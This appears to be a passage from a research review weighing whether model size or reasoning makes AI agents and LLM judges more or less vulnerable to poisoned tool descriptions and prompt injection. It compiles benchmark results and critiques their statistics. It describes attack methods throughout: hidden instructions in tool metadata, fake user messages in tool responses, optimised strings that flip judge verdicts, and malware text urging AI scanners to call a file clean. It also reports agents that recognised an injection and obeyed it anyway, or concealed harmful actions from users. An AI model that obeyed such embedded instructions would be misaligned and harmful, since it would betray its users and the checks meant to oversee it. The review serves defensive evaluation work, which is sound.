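| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3 Coder | 30 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 32 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
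| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | Unknown | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the zero-shot prompt, larger models tended to score higher. Among the 12 models of known size, the rank correlation between size and score is 0.72, where 1 means a larger model always scored higher and 0 means no relationship. With the tree-of-thoughts prompt, the correlation is −0.11. Across all prompts it is 0.42, which is too low to distinguish from chance with only 12 models.

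The three Gemma 3 models come closest to a clean comparison of sizes here because they belong to one family. Their zero-shot scores rise with size, from 0.57 to 0.68 to 0.84. With tree of thoughts, however, the largest of the three does worst.

These scores come from very few files. Ryan and colleagues collected 4,070 packages, but for this test they sampled only 10 malicious files and 93 benign ones. Some runs may have counted even fewer, because several models have an F1 of 0.92, which is impossible with 10 malicious files. With fewer than 10, the only way to get that score is six correct flags and one error, so a single mistake would separate those models from a perfect score. The correlation of 0.72 is therefore at most suggestive, especially since it comes from only one of the five prompts.

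Ryan and colleagues nevertheless advise practitioners to use small, cheap models alongside standard tools, arguing that larger models don't perform better. They base this claim about size on a different task, in which models had to identify which of 47 signs of malice a package contained. The correlation between size and performance was 0.43 (p = 0.16). With 12 models, a correlation must reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from size.

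The size analysis also excludes GPT-4.1, which had the best detection score by a wide margin, because its size is not public. If it is the largest of the 13 models, as is plausible, the correlation between size and overall detection score rises from 0.42 to 0.55, close to statistical significance. The data are consistent with either no benefit from size or a substantial one.

The advice to add standard tools has better support. In the identification task, the models missed 75% of "typosquatting" cases, in which a package's name imitates that of a popular one, and 60% of suspicious authors. They missed only 29% of commands run through the system shell, which are visible in the code. Detecting the first two depends on knowing which packages are popular and how an author has behaved in the past. A larger model may have learned some of this in training, but it can't look up a new publisher unless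 the harness provides a way to do so. Spoofed tool descriptions pose a similar problem.

### What a perfect score on 100 skills can support

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, report that SkillVetBench, their own review system, flagged all 78 confirmed malicious skills in a test and none of the 22 benign ones. A perfect score on so few skills is compatible with a fair number of errors elsewhere. By a standard method, the Wilson interval, the lower 95% limit on the true success rate after n successes in n attempts is:

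**n / (n + 3.84)**

The lower confidence bound on accuracy is 95% for the 78 malicious skills and 85% for the 22 benign ones, as the companion paper *SkillVetBench* (2026) also reports. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%, which is more than twice the rate of any SkillTrustBench model except GPT 5.5. A reviewer that wrongly flags one benign skill in ten would have about a 10% chance of clearing all 22. A reviewer would have to clear about 380 benign skills without a mistake to show, with the same confidence, that its false-positive rate is below 1%.

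The same method applied to SkillTrustBench puts the false-positive rate between 0.3% and 4.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and between 13% and 25% for GPT 5.5. The benchmark's 166 benign skills are enough to distinguish those two models, but not to distinguish Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised 2 false alarms, from Kimi 2.6, which raised 4.

The perfect score may be slightly off, because the companion paper also lists a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms alongside the 78 correct flags.

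Hossain and colleagues ran their system with four different models as well, and the share of skills flagged varied enormously.

| Model | Skills flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43% |
| "Llama-3.1-7B" | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35% |

They recommend using models with at least 7 billion parameters and good instruction-following, and combining several judges. The first three rows seem to support a minimum size, but Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters in total, flagged the fewest skills. These figures also don't measure recall. If they refer to the labelled set of 100 skills, as the companion paper states, a model that flagged 95 of them must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 benign ones.

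The table also appears to contain errors. It lists a Llama 3.1 model with 7 billion parameters, which Meta never released, and the system's public leaderboard gives very similar average scores for the 70-billion version. The leaderboard's entry for Qwen2.5-32B has the same average scores as the test, but its flag rate is 79.2% across 120 evaluations. Since 79.2% of 120 is 95, the "95%" in the table may be a count. The recommended minimum of 7 billion parameters therefore has little support.

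### Does size predict recall or false alarms?

Model size doesn't reliably predict detection or false alarms. The case for a link with false alarms is weaker, because the best evidence is mixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest false-alarm rate on SkillTrustBench, Qwen3.8-27B had fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4 on 2,000 benign packages, and GPT-4.1 had almost none on Python files. How readily a model flags something probably depends more on its training and the harness than on its size. High recall also doesn't guarantee that a model can tell malicious skills from benign ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), one detector caught 95.6% of malicious skills from unfamiliar sources but also flagged 62.4% of benign ones.

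Larger models may still have modestly better recall. SkillTrustBench could hardly have shown this, because every model already caught about 95% of the risky skills with the scanner's help. Tool descriptions leave more room for improvement, since both reviewers in *MCP-ITP* missed most of the optimised descriptions, which had no code to provide additional clues. A larger model's better understanding could matter more for tool descriptions than for skills.

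## Do larger and reasoning agents obey poisoned descriptions more often?

The evidence against using larger models as reviewers comes mostly from tests of agents. In several tests on models from 2024 and 2025, more capable agents obeyed poisoned tool descriptions more often, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models obeyed them far more often with reasoning on. The reasoning effect is consistent across the Qwen3 models, but much of it occurs because reasoning makes them better at carrying out the attack. The size effect is less consistent, and results from Anthropic's newest models contradict it.

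### MCPTox and inverse scaling

MCPTox, a benchmark from Wang and colleagues, includes 45 servers with a total of 353 tools. The text of their paper gives 1,348 test cases, but the counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497, the number Li and colleagues use. In each case, Wang and colleagues placed one poisoned tool next to a server's legitimate tools, gave the agent an ordinary user request, and recorded which tool it called and with what parameters.

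MCPTox tested 16 models in 20 settings, because the four Qwen3 models ran both with and without reasoning. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. It was highest for o1-mini (72.8%), DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%) and Phi-4 (70.2%), and lowest for Qwen3-14b without reasoning (5.1%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases, so open refusals can't explain the low scores of other models.

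Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. They call this inverse scaling, a term from McKenzie and colleagues' work on tasks where larger language models do worse.

The overall ranking supports this only loosely. Phi-4 has about 15 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini, a budget model, scored 61.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model than either, scored 34.3%. The difference by reasoning is clearer. The nine reasoning settings averaged 54%, and the other eleven averaged 23%. The Qwen3 models give the best comparison.

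| Model | MCPTox, reasoning off | MCPTox, reasoning on | MCP-ITP, reasoning off | MCP-ITP, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% | 7.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% | – | – |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% | 28.8% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-235b | 17.2% | 50.6% | 16.5% | 45.3% |

The last two columns come from Li and colleagues, who ran agents on the 548 MCPTox cases of implicit poisoning, using their optimised descriptions. Reasoning raised attack success in all seven comparisons, by 22 to 41 percentage points. Li and colleagues ran each setting only once, but effects this large and consistent are very unlikely to be due to chance.

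### Is there a size trend?

Both teams also claim that larger Qwen3 models are more vulnerable, noting that Qwen3-32b scored higher than Qwen3-8b. But Qwen3-235b was less vulnerable than Qwen3-32b in both tests and both modes, and Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than Qwen3-8b.

Li and colleagues optimised their descriptions against Qwen3-32b, which could have inflated that model's score but probably doesn't explain the order of the models. When they optimised against o1-mini instead, Qwen3-32b with reasoning still scored 61.7%, compared with 34.2% for Qwen3-235b and 32.1% for Qwen3-8b.

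The claim that larger models obey poisoned descriptions more often fits the results better if size means the number of parameters a model uses for each word. Qwen3-235b uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion, fewer than Qwen3-32b. When the models are ranked this way, attack success rises with size in every *MCP-ITP* comparison, and only Qwen3-14b is out of order in MCPTox. These results cover only three or four models from one family, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

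GPT-3.5-turbo's results in the *MCP-ITP* test shouldn't count for much on either side. It looks like a stronger counterexample because it is by far the oldest model tested and had the highest attack success rate of all 12 settings, at 84.2%, just above o1-mini's 82.9%. But on the hand-written descriptions, Li and colleagues report 48.2% for it, whereas Wang and colleagues report between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same type of attack. The two papers' results for the other 11 settings are close, so either one of the GPT-3.5-turbo results is wrong or the teams used different versions of the model.

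### When an attack fails because the agent is incapable

A weak model may escape an attack because it can't carry it out, which is no sign that it noticed anything. An attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent takes the hidden instruction into account, doesn't recognise and reject it, and then executes it correctly. As a formula:

**attack success rate = a × (1 − r) × c**

Here a is the chance that the instruction influences the agent's plan, r is the chance that the agent then recognises it as illegitimate and declines, and c is the chance that an agent that tries to comply succeeds. All three could be higher for a more capable model.

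Suppose a small model has a = 0.6, r = 0.05 and c = 0.3. Attacks on it succeed 17% of the time. A large model with a = 0.9, r = 0.3 and c = 0.95 recognises the instruction six times as often, but attacks on it succeed 60% of the time. The large model could easily be the better reviewer despite being more vulnerable as an agent, because a reviewer has to recognise the attack but doesn't need the skill to carry it out.

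Li and colleagues' breakdown of failed attacks gives a rough idea of c. Besides successes, they count the runs in which the agent called the poisoned tool itself, which doesn't achieve the attacker's goal, and the runs in which it ignored the poisoned description and called the right tool. A small remainder fits none of these categories.

| Model | Reasoning | Attack succeeded | Agent called the poisoned tool | Agent ignored the description |
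|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | Off | 7.4% | 24.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8b | On | 40.5% | 5.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-32b | Off | 28.8% | 21.7% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-32b | On | 69.9% | 3.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-235b | Off | 16.5% | 53.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-235b | On | 45.3% | 2.3% | 51.5% |

Wang and colleagues treat a call to the poisoned tool as a sign that the description manipulated the agent, though some of these calls may be ordinary mistakes. On their interpretation, the description influenced Qwen3-235b in 70.2% of runs without reasoning (16.5% plus 53.7%) and 47.6% with reasoning. Reasoning made this model more likely to ignore the poisoned description, even though it nearly tripled the attack success rate. The hand-written descriptions show the same pattern, with influence falling from 51.6% to 40.2%.

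Reasoning mainly increased how often the attack succeeded once the description had influenced the model. In those runs, the success rate rose from 24% to 95% for Qwen3-235b, from 57% to 95% for Qwen3-32b, and from 23% to 89% for Qwen3-8b. Reasoning also increased the share of runs that the description influenced in the two smaller models, by 13 points for Qwen3-8b and 23 points for Qwen3-32b. So reasoning does seem to make some models more responsive to poisoned text, but the headline increases exaggerate this effect.

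The breakdown also gives the size claim some support. Without reasoning, the share of runs in which the agent ignored the description fell as total size increased, from 66.7% to 48.9% to 29.8%, but this trend disappeared with reasoning on.

### Models that can carry out the attack but don't

Lack of ability doesn't explain every low score. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 2,000 attack instances of 12 types, with real tools. One type puts the malicious instruction in a tool's description, and another puts it in a tool's response, disguised as a message from the user. The table gives the attack success rates for these two types and the share of user tasks each model completed across all the attacks.

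| Model | Instruction in description | Fake user message in response | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 35.1% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 43.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.1% | 34.1% | 32.5% |
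| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 68.6% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

The first column is some of the best evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable to poisoned descriptions. The four models with the highest rates include the strongest in the test, and the other six all scored below 5%. GPT-4o-mini was able to carry out such attacks, because it did so 91.8% of the time when the instruction came in a response. The agents had fewer tools to choose from in those runs, which would have made the attack easier, but that is unlikely to explain the 89-point gap between its rates for responses and descriptions.

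GPT-4o-mini didn't recognise the attacks either, or it would presumably have recognised more of them in the responses. More likely, it paid little attention to instructions in descriptions, so its value of a in the formula was low. Such inattention wouldn't protect a reviewer, because a reviewer's prompt directs it to read the description closely.

Zhang and colleagues also report an inverse scaling law over all 12 attack types, with a correlation of 0.81 across the ten models between average attack success and user tasks completed. But completing a user task and completing an attack both require calling tools correctly, as they acknowledge, so some correlation would appear even if all the models were equally susceptible to injection. GPT-5 is an exception. It completed 84.3% of user tasks, but attacks on it succeeded 37.2% of the time, slightly below the average of 40.4%.

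Parameter counts predict these results poorly. The 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 scored the same on poisoned descriptions. Across all attack types, Qwen3 8B was more vulnerable than Qwen3 30B (47.2% against 27.1%), but it also completed more user tasks. Llama 3.3 70B was twice as vulnerable as Llama 3.1 70B.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *When the Manual Lies*, which they call the "Paradox of Capability". They ran eight models five times on each of 32 cases, then checked the test machine for traces of the attack. The attack success rate was 99.7% for GPT-4o, 98.0% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and two Claude models, and 72.3% for Qwen3 32B, the lowest.

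They suggest that weaker models like Qwen3 32B sometimes "failed safely" because they couldn't follow an attack's complex instructions. This is a fair description of the confound, but it doesn't fit their data well. Qwen3 32B completed 98% of users' tasks, and 96% of the attacks that required it to write and run malicious code succeeded. Its attack success rate was as low as 15% in only one category, unauthorised system commands, and it may have resisted those for some other reason.

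The newest models in the two papers, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from August 2025, and most of the others are older. The papers' results come from a period when agents rarely refused anything in a tool description.

### Newer models

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) provides the best evidence against a simple link between capability and vulnerability. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested every combination of 18 models, 12 agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 45 attack scenarios, 9,720 in all. The tools actually ran, and a server standing in for the attacker's logged any requests it received. A second full run gave the same result in 93.5% of combinations.

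Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid combinations, but the rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 combinations (1.5%), and Amazon Nova Pro in 245 of 493 (49.7%). Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models in the test, had the lowest rate, at 0.4%.

Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its combinations (42%), citing the poisoned description, so a lack of ability can't plausibly explain its low attack success rate. The highest refusal rate in MCPTox was below 3%. These refusals are more informative for choosing a reviewer than the low attack success rate, because an agent that cites the description as its reason for refusing has in effect flagged it.

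Some of the other low scores probably do reflect a model's inability to use the tools. DeepSeek-R1 was vulnerable in only 3.6% of combinations here, but it scored 70.9% in MCPTox and 90.0% in Liu and colleagues' test. Its rate was the same across nine of the 12 frameworks, as was that of Gemma 3 27B, which scored 4.1% overall. The simplest explanation is that neither model could use the tools in those nine frameworks, so both scored 0% there. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

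Recognising an attack doesn't always stop an agent from obeying it. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway. Liu and colleagues saw DeepSeek and Claude agents carry out an attack, detect that the result conflicted with the user's goal, and try to undo the damage.

### Does training against injection outweigh size?

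Shaikh and Montaruli's data allow a few comparisons between larger and smaller models from the same developer. The Claude models are compared by price tier in the table because their parameter counts aren't public.

| Developer | Smaller model | Attack success | Larger model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, older | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Anthropic, newer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
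| Mistral | Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% | Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% | Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |

The larger model was clearly more vulnerable at Mistral and Meta, by 9 and 16 percentage points. Meta's Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion parameters for each word, so that number doesn't explain the difference between them. At Anthropic, size made almost no difference among the older models or among the newer ones, but the newer models were several times less vulnerable than the older ones. Newer models aren't always less vulnerable, since Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2.

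Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a developer's investment in alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, predicts resistance better than size or age. This is plausible, and the gap between developers is much larger than any gap they found between sizes. But they didn't measure any developer's training, and developers differ in many other ways. They also acknowledge that some models may have seen similar attacks in training, because the attacks were based on published techniques. A model that has learned to reject familiar attacks might do much worse on new ones.

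Competitions in which people revise their attacks against live models are a harder test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest in which attacks hidden in third-party data succeeded 27.1% of the time across 22 models, compared with 5.7% for attacks sent to the model directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

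Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were both highly capable, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly vulnerable and Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. The competition is less informative about reasoning because the organisers switched it off for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Differences between models may partly reflect that choice.

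A success rate of 0.5% is also less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition.

The instructions in both competitions came from emails, files, web pages and similar data, and agents may treat tool descriptions differently. The same limit applies to *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on long tasks with instructions hidden in places such as files and terminal output. The correlation between attack success and a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation is not significant at the 5% level, which with 19 models requires about 0.46 in either direction.

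Nguyen and colleagues found a stronger correlation, of about 0.50, with the number of steps a model took on the same tasks without an attack. A model that takes more steps may read more of the hostile text or persist more in following it. The refusal rate was at most 1.0% for every model tested, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The frequent refusals of Opus 4.8 are therefore not typical of 2026 models.

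The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than capability did. On one set of cases, adding protective instructions to the agent's prompt reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but harmed the agents' ordinary work to varying degrees. A reviewer's prompt always contains instructions of this kind, so even an accurate attack success rate for an agent could greatly overstate how easily the same model would be misled as a reviewer.

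## Is a larger judge harder to talk into a false verdict?

Size alone doesn't seem to protect a judge. In tests on older models, commercial judges resisted injected text better than small open ones. But within families of open models, the larger judge was often as easy to mislead as the smaller one, and sometimes easier. Most of these judges graded answers, and none of the size comparisons involved spotting malicious text, so the results are only indirect evidence about reviewers of tool metadata.

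### From agents to judges

The evidence against using large models as reviewers comes mainly from agents that obeyed poisoned tool descriptions. A reviewer should be harder to exploit than an agent because its prompt warns that the text is suspect, it usually has no tools to misuse, and it returns only a label. But it still reads its instructions and the attacker's text in the same input, and the attacker only has to change that label, whereas hijacking an agent can require several tool calls with the right parameters.

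Attacks on judges have an easier goal than attacks on agents, and this affects small models most. Small agents sometimes escaped attacks because they tried to comply but failed. In the earlier formula, they had a low c, the chance that a model that tries to comply succeeds. Any model that can work as a reviewer can write "safe", so c is close to 1 for every judge, and small judges lose that protection.

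The table applies this to the invented small and large agents from the earlier example. The last row also doubles r, the chance that the model recognises and rejects the instruction.

| Situation | Attack success, small model | Attack success, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 17% | 60% |
| Judge (c = 1) | 57% | 63% |
| Judge, and the warning doubles r | 54% | 36% |

If the warning in the prompt helps each model in proportion to what it already recognises, the large model becomes the safer one, but if the warning helps neither, the large model remains slightly easier to mislead. We therefore can't infer how the models rank as judges from how they rank as agents.

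### Small open judges against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) compared five judges on four tasks, including code review and predicting which answer people prefer. The study used four attacks, ranging from a plain command to text that a search program revised according to the judge's output. An attack succeeded if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison. The first column of figures averages all four attacks.

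| Judge | Average attack success | Success of plain command | Verdict changed by plain command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9% | 66.7% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.6% | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.4% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4 | 37.0% | 32.4% | 18.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.1% | 29.8% | 16.9% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted much better than the open models. Their sizes are unpublished, but both are presumably far larger than 27 billion parameters. They date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier judges. Gemma 3 came out later, in 2025, and resisted less well, so a newer judge isn't necessarily safer.

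The two Gemma models are the only pair from one family. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that the smaller one is more vulnerable because attacks on it had a higher average success rate. But across the four attacks, the verdict changed 45% of the time for the 27B model and 30% for the 4B model. The paper doesn't say clearly whether these are shares of all attacks or only of successful ones. If they are shares of successful attacks, the overall rates would be about 28% and 20%, so the larger model is more vulnerable by this measure either way. The verdict is the better measure for a reviewer because an attack that lowers a severity score from "high" to "medium" still leaves the tool flagged.

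Each success rate should come from 200 trials, which would make it a multiple of half a percentage point, but many aren't. The stated margins of error are also too narrow. They are around four points for the open models, but 200 trials would give about seven. The four-point gap in average success between the Gemma models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the open and commercial models is too wide for that.

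The success rates in the table also seem to combine attacks where the attacker writes the text under review with attacks where the attacker alters the judge's own instructions. The author of a tool description can normally do only the first. The first kind succeeded 45% of the time on average and the second 59%, so the table probably overstates the danger from a tool's author. Success also varied by task, averaging 42% for code review, the task closest to checking a tool, and 61% for predicting human preferences.

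Different models seem to have partly different weaknesses. Attacks made for one open model worked 50% to 63% of the time on another open model, but only 22% to 35% of the time on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. When Maloyan and Namiot combined the votes of seven models from mixed families, attack success fell to between 10% and 19%.

### How much the set-up changes the result

A second study, *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025), tested two judges with 3 billion parameters each. Each judge had to choose the better of two answers after an attacker had added text to one. Random text changed the verdict in 1% to 2% of cases, hand-written text in about 5%, and text that software had optimised against the judge in just over 30%.

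This study tested no larger judge, so it can't show an effect of size, but it does show how much the set-up matters. Hand-written commands succeeded about 5% of the time against these judges, whereas the plain command in the first study succeeded 60% of the time against Llama 3.2 3B. These models are about the same size, yet the difference between them is larger than the gap between any two judges in the first study.

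How easily a judge is manipulated may depend partly on the format of its verdict. Raina and colleagues found judges much easier to manipulate when they score one text than when they compare two, according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer of tool metadata normally judges one description at a time, which is the more vulnerable format.

Robustness also depends on the prompt. Al Masoud and colleagues report that when the RobustJudge framework was used to test 15 attacks on 12 judges, changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. One attack succeeded every time against three open models with about 7 billion parameters, and about 70% of the time against GPT-4o. The commercial model again did better, but the gap of about 30 points is smaller than the largest shift from changing the template.

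A closed model may also be less protected than it looks, because an attacker can optimise text against an open model without the closed model's developer noticing, then try the result on the closed one. The survey reports that text that the JudgeDeceiver method optimised against Llama 3 8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. When Maloyan and colleagues ran JudgeDeceiver against their own two small judges, it succeeded only 23% to 24% of the time, so the survey's rates may not carry over to other tasks.

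### When vulnerability follows the model family

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested judges that check answers to mostly mathematical questions. The judge sees a question, a response and the correct answer, and decides whether the response matches it. The researchers used software to find short, natural-looking strings that turn a correct "no" into a "yes".

The more realistic version of the test added a string to the end of a wrong answer. The table gives the share of wrong answers for which at least one string led the judge to a false verdict.

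| Judge | Model family | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (8B) | Llama | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | Qwen | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen | 3.5% |
| Two judges trained from Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen | 0% |

*AdvJudge-Zero* describes the Llama-based judges as vulnerable and those from other families as mostly robust. Family explains more than size here, since a Llama model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than a Qwen model with 7 billion or a Gemma model with 4 billion. But the division isn't sharp, because Qwen3 30B scored only 4.5 points below Llama 3.2 3B, and with 200 wrong answers per judge that gap could easily be chance.

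Qwen3 30B accepted nearly three times as many wrong answers as Qwen3 4B. This may be partly because the researchers tried more strings on it, about 830 compared with between 344 and 531 on most of the general-purpose judges, including Qwen3 4B. Qwen3 30B also uses about 3 billion parameters for each word, fewer than Qwen3 4B. Ranking Qwen3 agents by that number made vulnerability rise more consistently with size, but ranking these two judges by it would reverse the trend.

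The number of attempts can matter greatly. In a harsher version of the test, the string replaced the whole response. The most widely effective string fooled Llama 3.3 70B on 32.7% of the questions in one set, the top ten together fooled it on 61.5%, and the full pool of 936 fooled it on 99.85%. Across six general-purpose judges with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, the full pools fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. These full-pool rates are upper limits for an attacker with hundreds of tries, and with that many tries the judge's size made no useful difference.

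The judges also differed in what fooled them. Most of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge imitated the formatting around a conversation or an answer. When the researchers excluded strings with such formatting or with telltale words like "answer" and "yes", Omni-Judge's error rate in the replacement test fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3 30B's error rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text fooled it too. A harness that strips suspicious formatting could therefore help some judges much more than others.

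Extra training changed the results far more than size did. After the researchers trained Qwen3 30B on examples of such strings, its error rate on strings found with other model families fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, though it was still 10.25% on a later batch of new strings. The model's parameter count didn't change, so its size can't have made the original weakness unavoidable.

### Do larger judges answer the question themselves?

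In their survey, Al Masoud and colleagues write that judges tend to answer the question themselves instead of assessing the answer they are given. They say this tendency grows with size, so robustness falls as capability rises. If that applied to reviewers, it would be a serious argument against large ones.

The claim goes back to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Using five sets of questions, they gave judges a question, the correct answer and one of ten worthless responses, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that announces a solution without giving one. Their false-positive rate is the share of these responses that a judge accepts. For a reviewer of tool metadata, the equivalent error is a missed attack, not a false alarm.

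| Judge | Worthless responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

The two Qwen2.5 models differ greatly, but the error rate doesn't rise steadily with size. Across seven Qwen2.5 models, it was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, was low again at 7 to 14 billion and climbed at 32 and 72 billion. The 0.5B model was still a poor judge, because its agreement with human graders on ordinary answers was barely better than chance. The 72B model agreed with the graders more closely than the 7B model did, but empty answers fooled it much more often.

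Other comparisons show a weaker effect or the opposite one. The two Llama 3 models differ by less than four points, and the larger one did better on one of the five question sets. The commercial models, which are probably large, accepted far fewer worthless responses than Qwen2.5 72B. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports results for the same ten responses on other judges. Averaged over four question sets, Qwen3 30B accepted at least one of the ten on slightly fewer questions than Qwen3 4B (86% against 89%), and Llama 3.3 70B did so on moderately fewer than Llama 3.2 3B (61% against 72%).

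Zhao and colleagues are also more careful about the cause than the survey is. They say that a full explanation is outside the scope of their paper and offer only "a preliminary hypothesis". But one of their experiments supports the idea that judges solve the question themselves. When they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge couldn't solve it and could only compare the response with the correct answer, Qwen2.5 72B's error rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on simple arithmetic problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics.

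The experiment doesn't rule out other causes. Removing the question also shortens the prompt, which could make an empty response more noticeable. On a set of general reasoning questions, removing the question lowered the error rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must cause most of the errors there.

*AdvJudge-Zero* provides more direct evidence. In it, a specialised judge called General-Verifier graded solutions that broke off before reaching an answer. The judge supplied an answer in its own explanation and then approved the solution. So judges sometimes fill in what is missing, but this case doesn't show that larger judges do it more.

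### Could the same thing happen when the task is to spot malice?

The failure can't occur in its original form in a review of tool metadata, because the reviewer has no question to solve and no correct answer to compare with the text. The worthless responses in the experiment also contained no instructions to the judge, so the result is not evidence that larger models follow embedded instructions more faithfully.

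A reviewer that recognises a tool's name may also judge its own idea of what the tool does instead of the text. For the invented tool `library_hours`, it might reason that an opening-hours tool needs only a branch and a date, conclude that it is harmless, and overlook an extra line in the description. This would be a detection miss. A larger model might be more prone to this because it has learned about more tools and can fill in more from memory, or less prone because a clear idea of what a tool needs makes an unusual request stand out.

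Researchers could test this by copying the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues removed the question. They would give each reviewer the same poisoned descriptions twice, once under the name of a well-known tool and once under a meaningless name. If the familiar name increased the share of clean verdicts, and more so for larger models, the argument against large judges would apply to tool review as well. Until then, the result for Qwen2.5 72B is a reason to check large reviewers for this error, but not to avoid them.

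### Attempts against AI scanners in real malware

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample, found outside the laboratory, with embedded text that tries to make an AI model abandon its analysis and report the file as clean. In *AI Evasion*, Check Point calls it the first documented case of its kind. The sample looked like an isolated component or an experiment, and Check Point Research could only speculate about why its author had included the text.

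The attempt failed in Check Point's reported tests. CyberMaterial's *New malware uses prompts to trick AI tools* lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its reasoning model o3 among the models that continued their analysis. According to Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless*, Check Point's own AI system flagged both the file and the attempted injection.

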